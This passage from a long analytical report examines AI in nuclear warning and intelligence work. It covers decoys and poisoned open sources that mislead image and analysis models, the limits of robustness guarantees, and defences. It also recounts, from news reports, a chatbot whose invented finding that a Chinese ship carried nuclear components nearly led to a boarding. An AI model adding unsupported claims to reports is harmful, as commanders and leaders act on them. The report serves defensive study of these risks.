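A fake could also mislead a leader without passing through an intelligence agency. Dumbacher warns that someone who had just watched a deepfake might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack.

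### Mixing secret and open data

AI analysis tools are generally more useful when they have more data, which encourages agencies to combine secret intelligence with commercial and open sources. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that combining sources also gives an opponent more places to interfere. Publishing a false web page is much easier than planting a file in a secret archive. If a model draws on both open and secret sources, that page can influence a classified assessment, and readers may trust the result more because it is classified.

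In one example from the article, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to both signals intelligence and open sources led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. An error in such a system can evidently come close to causing a confrontation, even if no one plants false data.

The Cipher Brief's *From Secrets to Sensors* argues the opposite, that intelligence agencies must rebuild themselves around open data and commercial technology to stay useful to decision-makers. Open sources catch things that secret ones miss, and excluding them would remove a way to check secret reports. A sensible compromise would be to run each assessment with and without the open data. If the warning appears only with the open data, analysts should tell the leader so, and collectors should look for confirmation elsewhere.

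### What a robustness guarantee covers

Engineers have a precise definition of robustness. Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values, and let f(x) be the model's label for it. The model is robust at x within a distance R if

$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le R$$

Here δ is the change to the image. Its size, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel.

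Nobody can test every possible change, but a method called randomized smoothing can provide a mathematical guarantee. Software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and runs the model on all of them. The smoothed model's answer is the label that the most copies receive. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a noisy copy receives that label with a probability of at least p, where p is more than one half, then the answer cannot change within the distance

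$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst case. If an opponent moves the image a distance d in the most damaging direction, the label's probability can fall no lower than

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

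In the example, a change of 0.5 leaves the probability at 91 percent or more. A change of 1.16 could lower it to 50 percent, at which point the model could output a different label.

The guarantee takes a lot of computing because software can only estimate p from the copies it runs. If 100 copies all receive the same label, a tester can be 99.9 percent confident only that p is above 0.933, which gives an R of 0.75. If 1,000 copies all receive the same label, the bound on p rises to 0.993 and R to 1.23. Checking a million images with 1,000 copies each would take a billion runs of the model. The noise also obscures detail, so developers have to train the model on noisy images, and it may still lose accuracy.

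A distance of 1.16 is small. In a greyscale image of 128 by 128 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by about 0.009, less than 1 percent of the range, produces a distance of 1.16. Changing just two pixels from black to white produces a larger one, √2, or about 1.41. A dummy launcher that changes 200 pixels by 0.3 each puts the image about 4.2 away from the same picture of an empty field.

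A larger R would not solve the problem of decoys either, because the guarantee is only that small changes will not alter the label, even if the label is wrong. If the smoothed model labels a dummy "launcher", it will still label it "launcher" after those changes.

Natural shifts also tend to be too large or too complicated for this kind of protection. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that methods that worked against artificial changes gave little or no consistent benefit on real ones. Models have improved much since 2020, but Shaya's results show that changes of scene still cause large losses.

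### Defences and what they cost

A provenance check can catch altered files. A satellite can attach a digital signature to each image, a code that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. Dumbacher wants participants in leaders' emergency conferences to consider only verified and unaltered data. Checking a signature is quick, but tracing an unsigned video from social media could take longer than a missile's flight, so in practice the rule would exclude much publicly available material. The rule would also admit signed photographs of decoys, because the files are authentic.

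Another defence is to detect unfamiliar inputs. Software can record a model's internal values for its training images, then flag any new image whose values are too far from them. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (2024) tests a detector of this kind on overhead images, with shifts that include new regions and categories missing from the training data. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that examining a group of images generally detects shift better than examining one at a time, but takes longer. A group method suits a change of season or satellite, but a single picture of a new launcher requires one of the weaker single-image methods.

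A flag means only that the image is unfamiliar. In a crisis, flags may become most frequent when staff have the least time to deal with them. A good dummy of a familiar launcher would not trigger a flag.

A model can also abstain by passing a case to a person when its confidence is below a set level. This works only if confidence falls when the model is wrong. Lehmann and colleagues removed the 10 percent of answers with the lowest confidence and found that the benefit shrank to nothing as the simulated damage to the images grew. Even if every removed answer had been wrong, accuracy under medium cloud would have risen only from 34 to about 38 percent. They also tested three ways of making the model's confidence better match its accuracy.

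| Method | Result under simulated cloud | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the probabilities using clean images | No improvement: for models trained on overhead images, the calibration error was 0.400 before and 0.403 after | 400 labelled images per dataset |
| Averaging five versions of the model's final layer | Partial improvement under medium cloud, but one model became worse under the heaviest | Five final layers to train and run |
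| Replacing the final layer with one that estimates its own uncertainty | Calibration error roughly halved under heavy cloud | Error on clean images tripled, from about 0.036 to 0.108, and training cost more |

None of them would let an agency rely on the model's confidence in bad conditions. It would be safer to base abstention on something outside the model, such as a separate measurement of cloud cover.

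Combining different kinds of sensor offers more protection because an opponent has to deceive all of them, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it for this reason. Reifschneider measured how well this might work for disguised boats by comparing the camera's label with the boat's movement. The test added simulated attacks to recorded boat traffic and used ships' position broadcasts in place of radar. When a boat labeled a pleasure boat headed straight for the protected site at 15 to 20 knots, checking how fast it was approaching the site caught it 94 to 95 percent of the time, while checking its speed alone caught it 12 percent.

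Together, the two checks wrongly flagged 4.9 percent of all harmless approaches and 12.3 percent of those by pleasure boats. At that rate, a port with 200 pleasure boats approaching each day would have about 25 false alarms a day. An attacker could also avoid the checks by coming in slowly, which would take at least 31 minutes from six nautical miles out, or by turning towards the site at the last moment, which would leave about a minute's warning.

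Analysts could apply the same idea to missile launchers. An apparent launcher that never moves and gives off no heat may be a dummy, and an apparent fuel tanker that spends three days in a forest clearing deserves another look. A second model examining the same picture would help less, because different models often make the same mistakes.

Finally, staff need a way to work when they no longer trust the data. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a study for the British Foreign Office, warns that an ordinary malfunction and a deliberate attack can be hard to tell apart, and that confusing them could cause a dangerous miscalculation. Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* shares this concern and recommends more varied early-warning systems and rehearsed backup channels. A fallback should therefore start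 under preset conditions, such as failed signatures or a sudden rise in unfamiliar images, without waiting to establish the cause.

Human analysts cannot replace the model's full coverage. At a minute per image, they could check 2,000 images from the most important sites in about four eight-hour shifts, provided the agency has chosen those sites beforehand and kept its analysts in practice. An opponent might trigger the fallback to reduce what the agency can see. Briefers would then have to tell the leader which places nobody had searched, because a map with no launchers looks the same whether the launchers are absent or the data are missing.

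## When a language model writes the intelligence report

Decoys and poisoned files mislead a model by giving it false information, but a language model can also produce a false finding from accurate documents. That finding may read as smoothly as a true one. According to CNN, a chatbot's false finding nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship in 2026.

### From question to draft

Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot whether the brigade at the missile garrison is preparing to launch. The agency holds far more documents than a model can read at once, so software first has to pick out a few. It has already cut every document into passages and converted each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way and scores each passage by the angle between the two vectors:

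$$s(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's vector. The score is 1 when the two point in the same direction and about 0 when the question and passage have nothing in common. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, the software gives the model the highest-scoring passages, perhaps 20 of them, and tells it to answer from those alone.

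The model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability it gives to a whole answer is

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n\mid q,D)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},q,D)$$

where D is the set of retrieved passages and each w is a token. The passages influence every token, but so does everything the model learned in training. Nothing in the formula tests whether a finished sentence follows from the passages.

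Say the chatbot drafts this: "The brigade has cancelled leave and moved six launchers out of the garrison in preparation for a launch." The informant's report supports the first claim and the satellite images support the second. No document supports the last five words, which the model may have added because such phrases often follow news of moving launchers. Other mistakes can enter earlier or later:

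- The search misses a local bulletin about a flood, because the bulletin never mentions the brigade.
- The software cuts the informant's report in two, and the model receives the claim about leave but not the warning that this informant has been wrong before.
- The model merges last year's exercise with this week's movements.
- Someone asks for a shorter version, and "may have moved" becomes "has moved".

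An analyst can catch the invented purpose by comparing the draft with its sources. The missing flood bulletin is harder to notice, because every sentence in the draft could match a retrieved passage and the conclusion still be wrong. To find the bulletin, someone has to search again with different words, starting with terms for innocent explanations.

### How often models add unsupported claims

In the simplest test, a model summarizes one article using only the information in it. Vectara, a software company, runs such a test and has a second model check each summary against the article. On its older set of short articles, the best models of 2025 added unsupported material to fewer than 2 percent of summaries. In November 2025 the company introduced a harder set of more than 7,700 articles, some about 24,000 words long. Several leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had error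 rates above 10 percent on the harder set. The checking model makes mistakes too, so these rates are approximate.

Chatbots that find their own sources have a harder task. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers that consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31 percent and major inaccuracies in 20 percent.

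Language models can also miss relevant facts in long documents. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) tested this by hiding one relevant sentence in a long text and asking a question that shared almost no words with it. In one example, the hidden sentence said that a character lived next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asked who had been to Dresden, where the opera house is. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3 percent on short texts to 69.7 percent on texts of about 24,000 words. Analysts often face this problem, since a shipping document may list a material by its trade name while the question is about nuclear weapons.

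GPT-4o dates from 2024, and models released in 2026 probably do better on all these tests. None of the tests used secret intelligence, which is full of code names, fragments and deliberate lies, so error rates could be higher on that material.

Even a low error rate per claim adds up over a whole report. If each claim has a 98 percent chance of being supported, and errors are unrelated, the chance that a report with 30 claims contains at least one unsupported claim is

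$$1-0.98^{30}\approx 0.45$$

Most of those errors would be harmless. The danger is an error in the one claim that would make a commander act.

### Why war games do not measure accuracy

In the best-known tests of language models on nuclear matters, researchers describe a crisis and ask the model what a state should do, rather than asking it to write an intelligence report. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and wording to make 9,514 prompts. They gave each of eight models every prompt five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

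The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM) of answers. Most of these choices were threats, including 22 of GLM's 23 percentage points. Gemini chose actual nuclear use most often (1.9 percent of answers), but it also chose no escalation most often (58 percent). The paper also describes an earlier simulation by Payne in which models led opposing states and the norm against using nuclear weapons did not restrain them.

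None of these percentages is an error rate, because the researchers have no correct answer to compare the model's response with. The scenario states what has happened, and the model chooses how to respond. In warning, the model would have to work out what has happened, and that question has a correct answer even if nobody knows it yet. How often a model chooses nuclear options therefore doesn't show how accurately it reads intelligence. A model that never chose one could still mistake every exercise for an attack. The results would matter more if a staff asked the model to draft options for the president.

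In the benchmark, all five runs gave the same answer on only 43 percent of escalation prompts, although the researchers also shuffled the order of the options each time, which may explain some of the disagreement. An analyst can run a similar check with little effort by asking a chatbot the same question five times. If the findings differ, none of them is ready to send. Getting the same finding five times proves much less, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

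### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii provided the initial intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. Hindustan Times, retelling CNN's story, says the chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence from government holdings and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent out the report.

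Armed military personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence. They discovered that a chatbot had helped produce it and had misidentified the material, so they stopped the operation. The ship continued on its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

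All of CNN's sources for the episode are anonymous, and some details have fewer sources than others. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* gives the clearest breakdown: four sources said the military moved to intercept the ship, two said personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were airborne. Some other outlets attribute all three details to all four sources. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, did not immediately answer a later request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

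CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. That distinction may matter less than it seems. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

The retellings also differ on who gathered the sources. Most say the chatbot did, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst gave it the mix of secret and open material. In that case, the chatbot more likely misread something the analyst already had, whereas a chatbot that found the documents itself may have based its conclusion on ones the analyst never saw.

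Many outlets carried the story, but their accounts all rely on CNN's sources, so they do not corroborate it. One account also shows how rewriting can inflate a claim. The original report concerned components, but the headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* describes the false report as placing "nuclear arms on board".

An anonymous source judged that the episode "almost started a war." This is the least certain part of the story, because officials stopped the operation before anyone reached the ship, and a boarding might have led only to a diplomatic crisis. The core of the account, the planned interception, is more believable because four people described it. One source also said that similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but did not say how many.

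### Where a check could have stopped the report

TechRadar points out that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation. The missing checks in this table are therefore inferred from what happened.

| Step | What seems to have gone wrong | Check that was missing or failed |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst asks a chatbot about the manifest | A general-purpose tool takes on a specialist's question | Ask someone who knows nuclear materials to read the cargo entry |
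| The chatbot combines the sources | It identifies the material wrongly | Make it show the exact passage behind the identification |
| The analyst accepts the answer | The error goes unnoticed | Open that passage and read it |
| AI formats the report | An inference now looks like established intelligence | Compare the final text with the original documents and label the AI's part |
| The analyst sends the report out | Recipients receive a false conclusion | Have a reviewer examine the evidence before release |
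| Commanders prepare to board | Aircraft take off before anyone has found the error | Examine the evidence before moving forces |

Officials eventually made the last check. They had time because a cargo ship is slow. At 14 knots it covers 84 nautical miles in six hours, so waiting that long to examine the evidence would probably have done little harm. A false report that a rival was dispersing its missiles would put leaders under more pressure to act before checking. If they moved bombers in response, the rival might actually disperse its missiles, making the false report seem correct.

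The second use of AI probably made the error harder to see, though it did not cause it. A chatbot's answer is recognizable as such on a screen, but once this one was in the usual format, commanders treated it like any other report, a habit that long predates AI. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, likewise concludes that the familiar format apparently made flawed analysis look conventional.

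Some intelligence veterans told CNN that AI increases the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts who are used to such tools may trust them too readily, according to Ynetnews. Officials also said that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information.

### What Directives 203 and 206 require

US intelligence agencies already have two standards that address most of these failures, although neither was written with language models in mind. The Director of National Intelligence issued both in their current form in 2015.

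Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, explain what is uncertain, consider alternative explanations, and separate information from their own assumptions and judgements. It also gives probability ranges for words that express likelihood. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" 80 to 95 percent, and "almost certain" 95 to 99 percent.

The directive distinguishes the likelihood of an event from confidence, which is how solid the basis for the judgement is, and analysts must not put the two in the same sentence. An analyst could write that a ship was likely to be carrying weapons components, then say in a separate sentence that confidence was low because the identification rested on one manifest entry.

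Directive 206 requires a finished analytic product to cite its sources, so that a reader can trace them, and to describe anything that affects their quality, such as an informant's access or possible motives. It also provides for a summary of the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole.

The ship report seems to have fallen short of Directive 203 in at least one way, by presenting a chatbot's inference as fact. It is not public whether the report stated a likelihood or a level of confidence. It is also unclear whether the directives applied, because they govern analytic products of the intelligence community and this report came from a military command. The report may also have been in the format agencies use for raw information, which Directive 206's rules for finished analysis do not cover. In that case, readers might have assumed that a source had reported the nuclear components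 directly.

A language model could also produce a report that meets the directives in form only. It can write "very likely" because intelligence reports often contain the phrase, but the phrase indicates a probability of 80 to 95 percent only if the model is calibrated. It can cite a real document for every sentence, but the documents might not support the sentences. A reviewer who checks only that the citations are there would approve the report.

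### Four remedies

**Citing every claim.** The software could attach to each claim the exact passage that supports it, whereas a conventional endnote might cite a whole document. Claims would then be faster to check, but someone would still have to check them. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) compared statements in models' medical answers with the sources the models cited. For GPT-4o with web search, the sources did not support about 30 percent of individual statements, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported. An agency can automate part of the check by requiring the model to quote its evidence word for word and using an ordinary program to search for the quotation in the original file. That would catch invented quotations, but a model can quote a manifest correctly and still misunderstand what the cargo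 is.

To check a claim against its raw source, a person opens the intercept or the manifest and reads it. At three minutes a claim, checking a 30-claim report would take an hour and a half. Strategic warning allows that much time, but an attack with missiles already in the air does not. Analysts can save time by removing each claim in turn, seeing whether the conclusion still holds, and checking only the claims it depends on. In the ship case, the whole report depended on one claim, and checking it might have taken minutes. Some raw sources need a translator or a clearance that the analyst lacks, so the agency would have to arrange access beforehand. Reading the cited source also cannot reveal a document that the search missed.

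**Labelling AI-drafted text.** With a label, commanders would have known before any aircraft took off that a chatbot was involved. But a general label will soon lose its value if nearly every report has one. More than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used the department's GenAI.mil service within five months, according to TechRadar. A more useful label would record what the AI did. Readers need not act on "AI corrected the grammar", but a commander who reads "AI identified the cargo, and no person has confirmed it" knows what to ask. The label should also stay with the claim when someone copies it into another report or a briefing slide, since a leader is unlikely to see the original.

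An agency can also give a second analyst the question and the documents, but not the chatbot's conclusion, and have them write a separate finding. Someone then compares the two findings. The second analyst has no suggested answer to confirm and may notice what the first search missed, especially if they run their own search. They should not put the question to another chatbot, which may well make the same errors. This remedy takes the most staff time, and both analysts will be wrong if the documents are false. An agency could reserve it for findings that might cause someone to move forces or raise an alert.

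If an agency could adopt only one of these measures, the best choice would be reading the raw source behind the decisive claim. This takes little effort, needs no new software, and would probably have stopped the ship report before release. Even if the manifest was ambiguous, the analyst would have seen that the nuclear components were an inference and could have said so in the report. Findings about an enemy's intentions are harder to check this way because there may be no single document to read, so the second analyst is worth the extra work for those.

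## How analysts and leaders use a machine's warning

An analyst could probably have stopped the false report about the Chinese ship by reading the raw source behind its main claim, but analysts who trust a chatbot have little reason to do so. Trusting a machine's output without checking it is called automation bias. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's output despite good evidence that it is reliable.

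Trusting a faulty machine and overriding a correct one have both contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which faults in the Patriot missile system's automated aircraft identification, and a military practice of defaulting to its automated settings, contributed to three deaths. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

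### Experiments with civilians and cadets

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a partly hidden aircraft and either ten or seven seconds to judge it. They gave an answer, received advice labeled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and some rounds had none.

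Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Advice that is right half the time will contradict about half of all first answers, so participants deferred to it in nearly half of the disagreements. They had little to lose by doing so, because they had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. After adjusting for other differences, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that chance at 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most.

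Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey, looking only at the easier rounds, where careful study could settle the answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it in 8.3 percent of rounds and civilians in 18.2 percent, after adjustment.

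These rates include rounds in which the participant's first answer was wrong, so there was no correct answer to abandon. If first answers were right as often as in practice (77 percent for cadets, 52 percent for civilians), the raw counts imply that when the AI contradicted a correct answer, cadets abandoned it about 10 percent of the time and civilians about 35 percent.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and concludes that aversion was much more common than automation bias. This is doubtful, because only about half the rounds had correct advice, so participants would have had to reject it roughly nine times in ten. More likely, the count includes rounds in which the advice matched their first answer, so there was nothing to change.

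### Experiments with serving personnel

*Black Box Warfare* (Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross, 2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a close copy of a real AI targeting system. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when participants saw more detailed information. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but stresses that this is one study with clear limitations. He gives the direction of the effects but not their size.

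A reader commenting on *AI for Military Support* (2026), Schneier's blog post about the experiment, wondered whether people are more careful when they know researchers are watching. The reader cited reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved targets suggested by an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Either way, an approval rate does not show whether people trusted the system too much or too little, because that depends on how often its recommendations were right.

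The most senior participants were officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, surveyed in October 2023 for *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026). Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology used in a large war and rated their trust in it. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. High civilian casualties had the largest effect, lowering trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest level. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation.

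Lushenko presents these results as evidence about strategic decisions, but in the scenario, Army forces used the technology on the battlefield. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" for strike systems with no human to hold accountable. Preparations for a nuclear attack are so rare that nearly all the alarms from a system with 95 percent accuracy could be false.

| Study | What resembles a nuclear warning crew | What differs most |
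|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Seconds to judge an ambiguous object | Civilians with nothing at stake |
| Kahn and colleagues | The same task, done by future officers | Students with little experience of the job |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Military personnel using a copy of a real system | They approve strikes and do not assess an attack on their own country |
| Lushenko | Senior officers, some of whom may later advise leaders | They rate a description and have no machine output to accept or reject |

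None of these studies reproduces a crew's long experience with one system. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues point out in *Prove It Before You Use It* (2023) that a warning system will correctly report "no attack" so often that operators may overestimate its accuracy. A program that always reported "no attack" would have been right every time so far. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Experiments in which half the advice is wrong may therefore understate how much a crew trusts a report of "no attack".

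Every past warning of a nuclear attack was false, so a crew may be too quick to dismiss a real one. The aircraft experiments could not test whether people overlook a threat because the system gave no alert.

### What changes how much people rely on AI

In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. These rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure. Having three fewer seconds to answer a survey question is also a poor approximation of the pressure people would feel if they believed missiles were on their way.

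Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey said their adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it said testing was still under way. The matched civilians barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues read this as well-calibrated trust, but the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description, so the label carried no information about its accuracy. The cadets could not have known this, and in real service it makes sense to trust a tested system more. Still, the result suggests that an undeserved claim of testing could mislead trained officers more than civilians. A confidence score could mislead them in the same way if nobody has checked its calibration.

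More information removed the Israeli participants' reluctance to use the AI, which is an improvement only if the recommendations deserved approval. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. An explanation is more useful if it helps the analyst check the claim. An alert about missile launchers, for example, should open the original image at the right place instead of offering a fluent paragraph on why the model is confident, which gives the analyst nothing to check.

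Training is a plausible reason for the cadets' better results, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it, because the cadets were also better at the task, knew more about AI and took the survey three years later. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, which makes training a more likely explanation but does not rule out others. The earlier survey also suggests a risk in short courses, since people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it most. However, that survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course.

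Whether it helps to judge before seeing the machine's answer remains untested here, because everyone in both aircraft experiments answered first. There is a good statistical reason to do it anyway. Take the earlier example of an alert with about a 1 percent chance of being right. An officer who judges the evidence alone might confirm 90 percent of true alerts and 10 percent of false ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. If the officer's errors are unrelated to the machine's, their agreement raises the probability to about 8 percent. An officer who has already seen the machine's verdict might confirm 99 percent of true alerts and 80 percent of false ones:

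$$\frac{0.99}{0.80}\approx 1.2$$

That officer's agreement leaves the probability at about 1.2 percent. A leader would hear "an officer has confirmed it" in both cases, although the second confirmation adds almost no evidence. These rates are invented, but an agency could measure the real ones by mixing known false alerts into training exercises. It would also have to let the officer choose some of the evidence, because someone who sees only the images the model selected is not judging independently.

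### More time to think or faster action

Cotton's promise of more "decision space" depends on leaders getting the minutes that software saves. In the earlier rough calculation for a missile from Russia, the president had ten minutes left after staff took eight for their assessment. If AI cut the assessment to two minutes, the president would have 16.

Radars detect a missile later than satellites do, however, and faster software does not make them detect it any sooner. Staff would finish their assessment earlier and then wait longer for radar confirmation. If they or the president used the extra minutes to act before that confirmation, they would be relying on only one type of sensor.

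*When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that people have less room to deliberate when AI makes recommendations faster than they can question them. Shereshevsky adds that armies with greater capacity are tempted to use it. In his example, people might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could find 50 in a day. The war in Iran supports this concern. US forces used Maven to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and they attacked thousands of targets in a short period.

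A president deciding whether to retaliate has much less reason to hurry than a commander with a long list of targets, except to save missiles that might be destroyed in their silos. So the evidence from Iran applies better to the days before a missile attack, when each side may rush to move its forces first, than to an attack already under way. If AI finds signs of preparation three days earlier, leaders could use that time to collect more evidence or call their rival, but they could also order an alert sooner, on weaker evidence.

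### Shanahan's warning about false confidence

John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that AI across nuclear command and the systems around it may give leaders false confidence in the information they use. He is less worried about a machine launching missiles, because he thinks states can easily prohibit that. His warning includes systems that seem unrelated to nuclear weapons, such as Maven's image models and chatbots that staff use for planning. Errors from several models could combine, and decision-makers might not know that AI had shaped any part of what they were seeing.

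Suppose a briefing map shows a missile brigade preparing to attack. It depends on four findings: the objects are launchers, the tracks belong to different vehicles, the movement is abnormal and its purpose is hostile. If each finding has a 90 percent chance of being right given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are right is

$$0.9^4\approx 0.66$$

The map may show only the conclusion. A leader who treats that conclusion as one established fact will be more confident than the evidence justifies, even though each model performed as its developers promised.

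Shanahan expects stress and lack of time to strengthen automation bias. The experiments did not test this, since none of them created that kind of stress. Participants in the aircraft and Israeli experiments knew when their information came from AI, and some trusted it less for that reason. A president cannot do the same with a map that doesn't label which information came from AI.

Shanahan also observes that a crisis may leave no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. He wants agencies to trace AI's influence beforehand and to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He is making a forecast and cites no nuclear warning that went wrong in this way. The report about the Chinese ship, published after he wrote, is a reason to take his forecast seriously.

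### Delaying retaliation until an attack is confirmed

Leaders could also gain time by making retaliation less urgent. Falcone and colleagues support a proposal by Adm. James Winnefeld, a former NORAD commander, for the "decide under attack" policy mentioned earlier. After a warning, the president could order a strike but delay it until there was better evidence, such as detections by more sensors or confirmation that warheads had landed. If the warning proved false, the president could cancel the strike. The president could keep bombers on the ground in the meantime to avoid alarming the rival.

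The main objection is that the president or the missiles might not survive the wait. Falcone and colleagues answer that the order would already exist, so forces could carry it out even if the president died or communications failed. They also cite simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles survived a first strike. Russia's silos would be partly empty by then, leaving fewer military targets to hit. The number of surviving missiles depends on assumptions about the attack, but submarines at sea strengthen the argument.

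The harder problem is cancelling the order. An opponent who faked an attack convincingly could then try to cut communications so that the cancellation never arrived. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge this risk and reply that other channels would still work because no real attack had destroyed them. That is probably true in most cases, but if communications did fail, a crew holding a delayed order would launch, whereas a crew with no order would do nothing. Making the order lapse when communications fail would prevent this, but the order would then also lapse if a real attack cut communications, unless the crew could confirm for itself that nuclear weapons had exploded.

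Delay would still make AI errors much less dangerous. If a model mistook a rocket for an attack, the president would probably have to cancel a launch order, instead of having launched a missile that nobody could recall. Delay would also make faster AI assessment less valuable, because the president would be waiting for physical proof anyway.

### Acting before a missile flies

Military planners call action against missiles before they are fired "left of launch", because it comes to the left of the launch on a timeline. It can involve sabotage or a cyberattack. Its most dangerous form is a strike on a rival's launchers, prompted by a warning that the rival is preparing to launch.

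AI makes a first strike more tempting because it can help find an opponent's nuclear weapons. Shanahan writes that if a state could reliably locate its opponent's mobile launchers and submarines, the opponent might doubt that it could retaliate after an attack, which would give both more reason to strike first. The opponent might also move its launchers more often to protect them, which is the activity that the first state's software treats as a warning.

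Before a launch, analysts have no exhaust plume or flight path to check with two kinds of sensor, and an exercise can look the same as real preparations. They can confirm that the launchers are there, but the decision to fire them may be known only to a few people, or may not have been made.

Waiting for proof doesn't solve this problem, because the proof would be the launch that the strike was supposed to prevent. Mobile launchers add more pressure, because one moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 20 kilometres away in half an hour, so a commander may want to attack before anyone checks again.

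An error might also go undiscovered after a strike. In the false alarm of November 1979, no missiles arrived and everyone knew the warning had been wrong. But if a country struck launchers that were only taking part in an exercise, the absence of a missile attack would look like success. If the rival retaliated, that could seem to prove that it had been planning to attack all along.

### What a person can check in the available minutes

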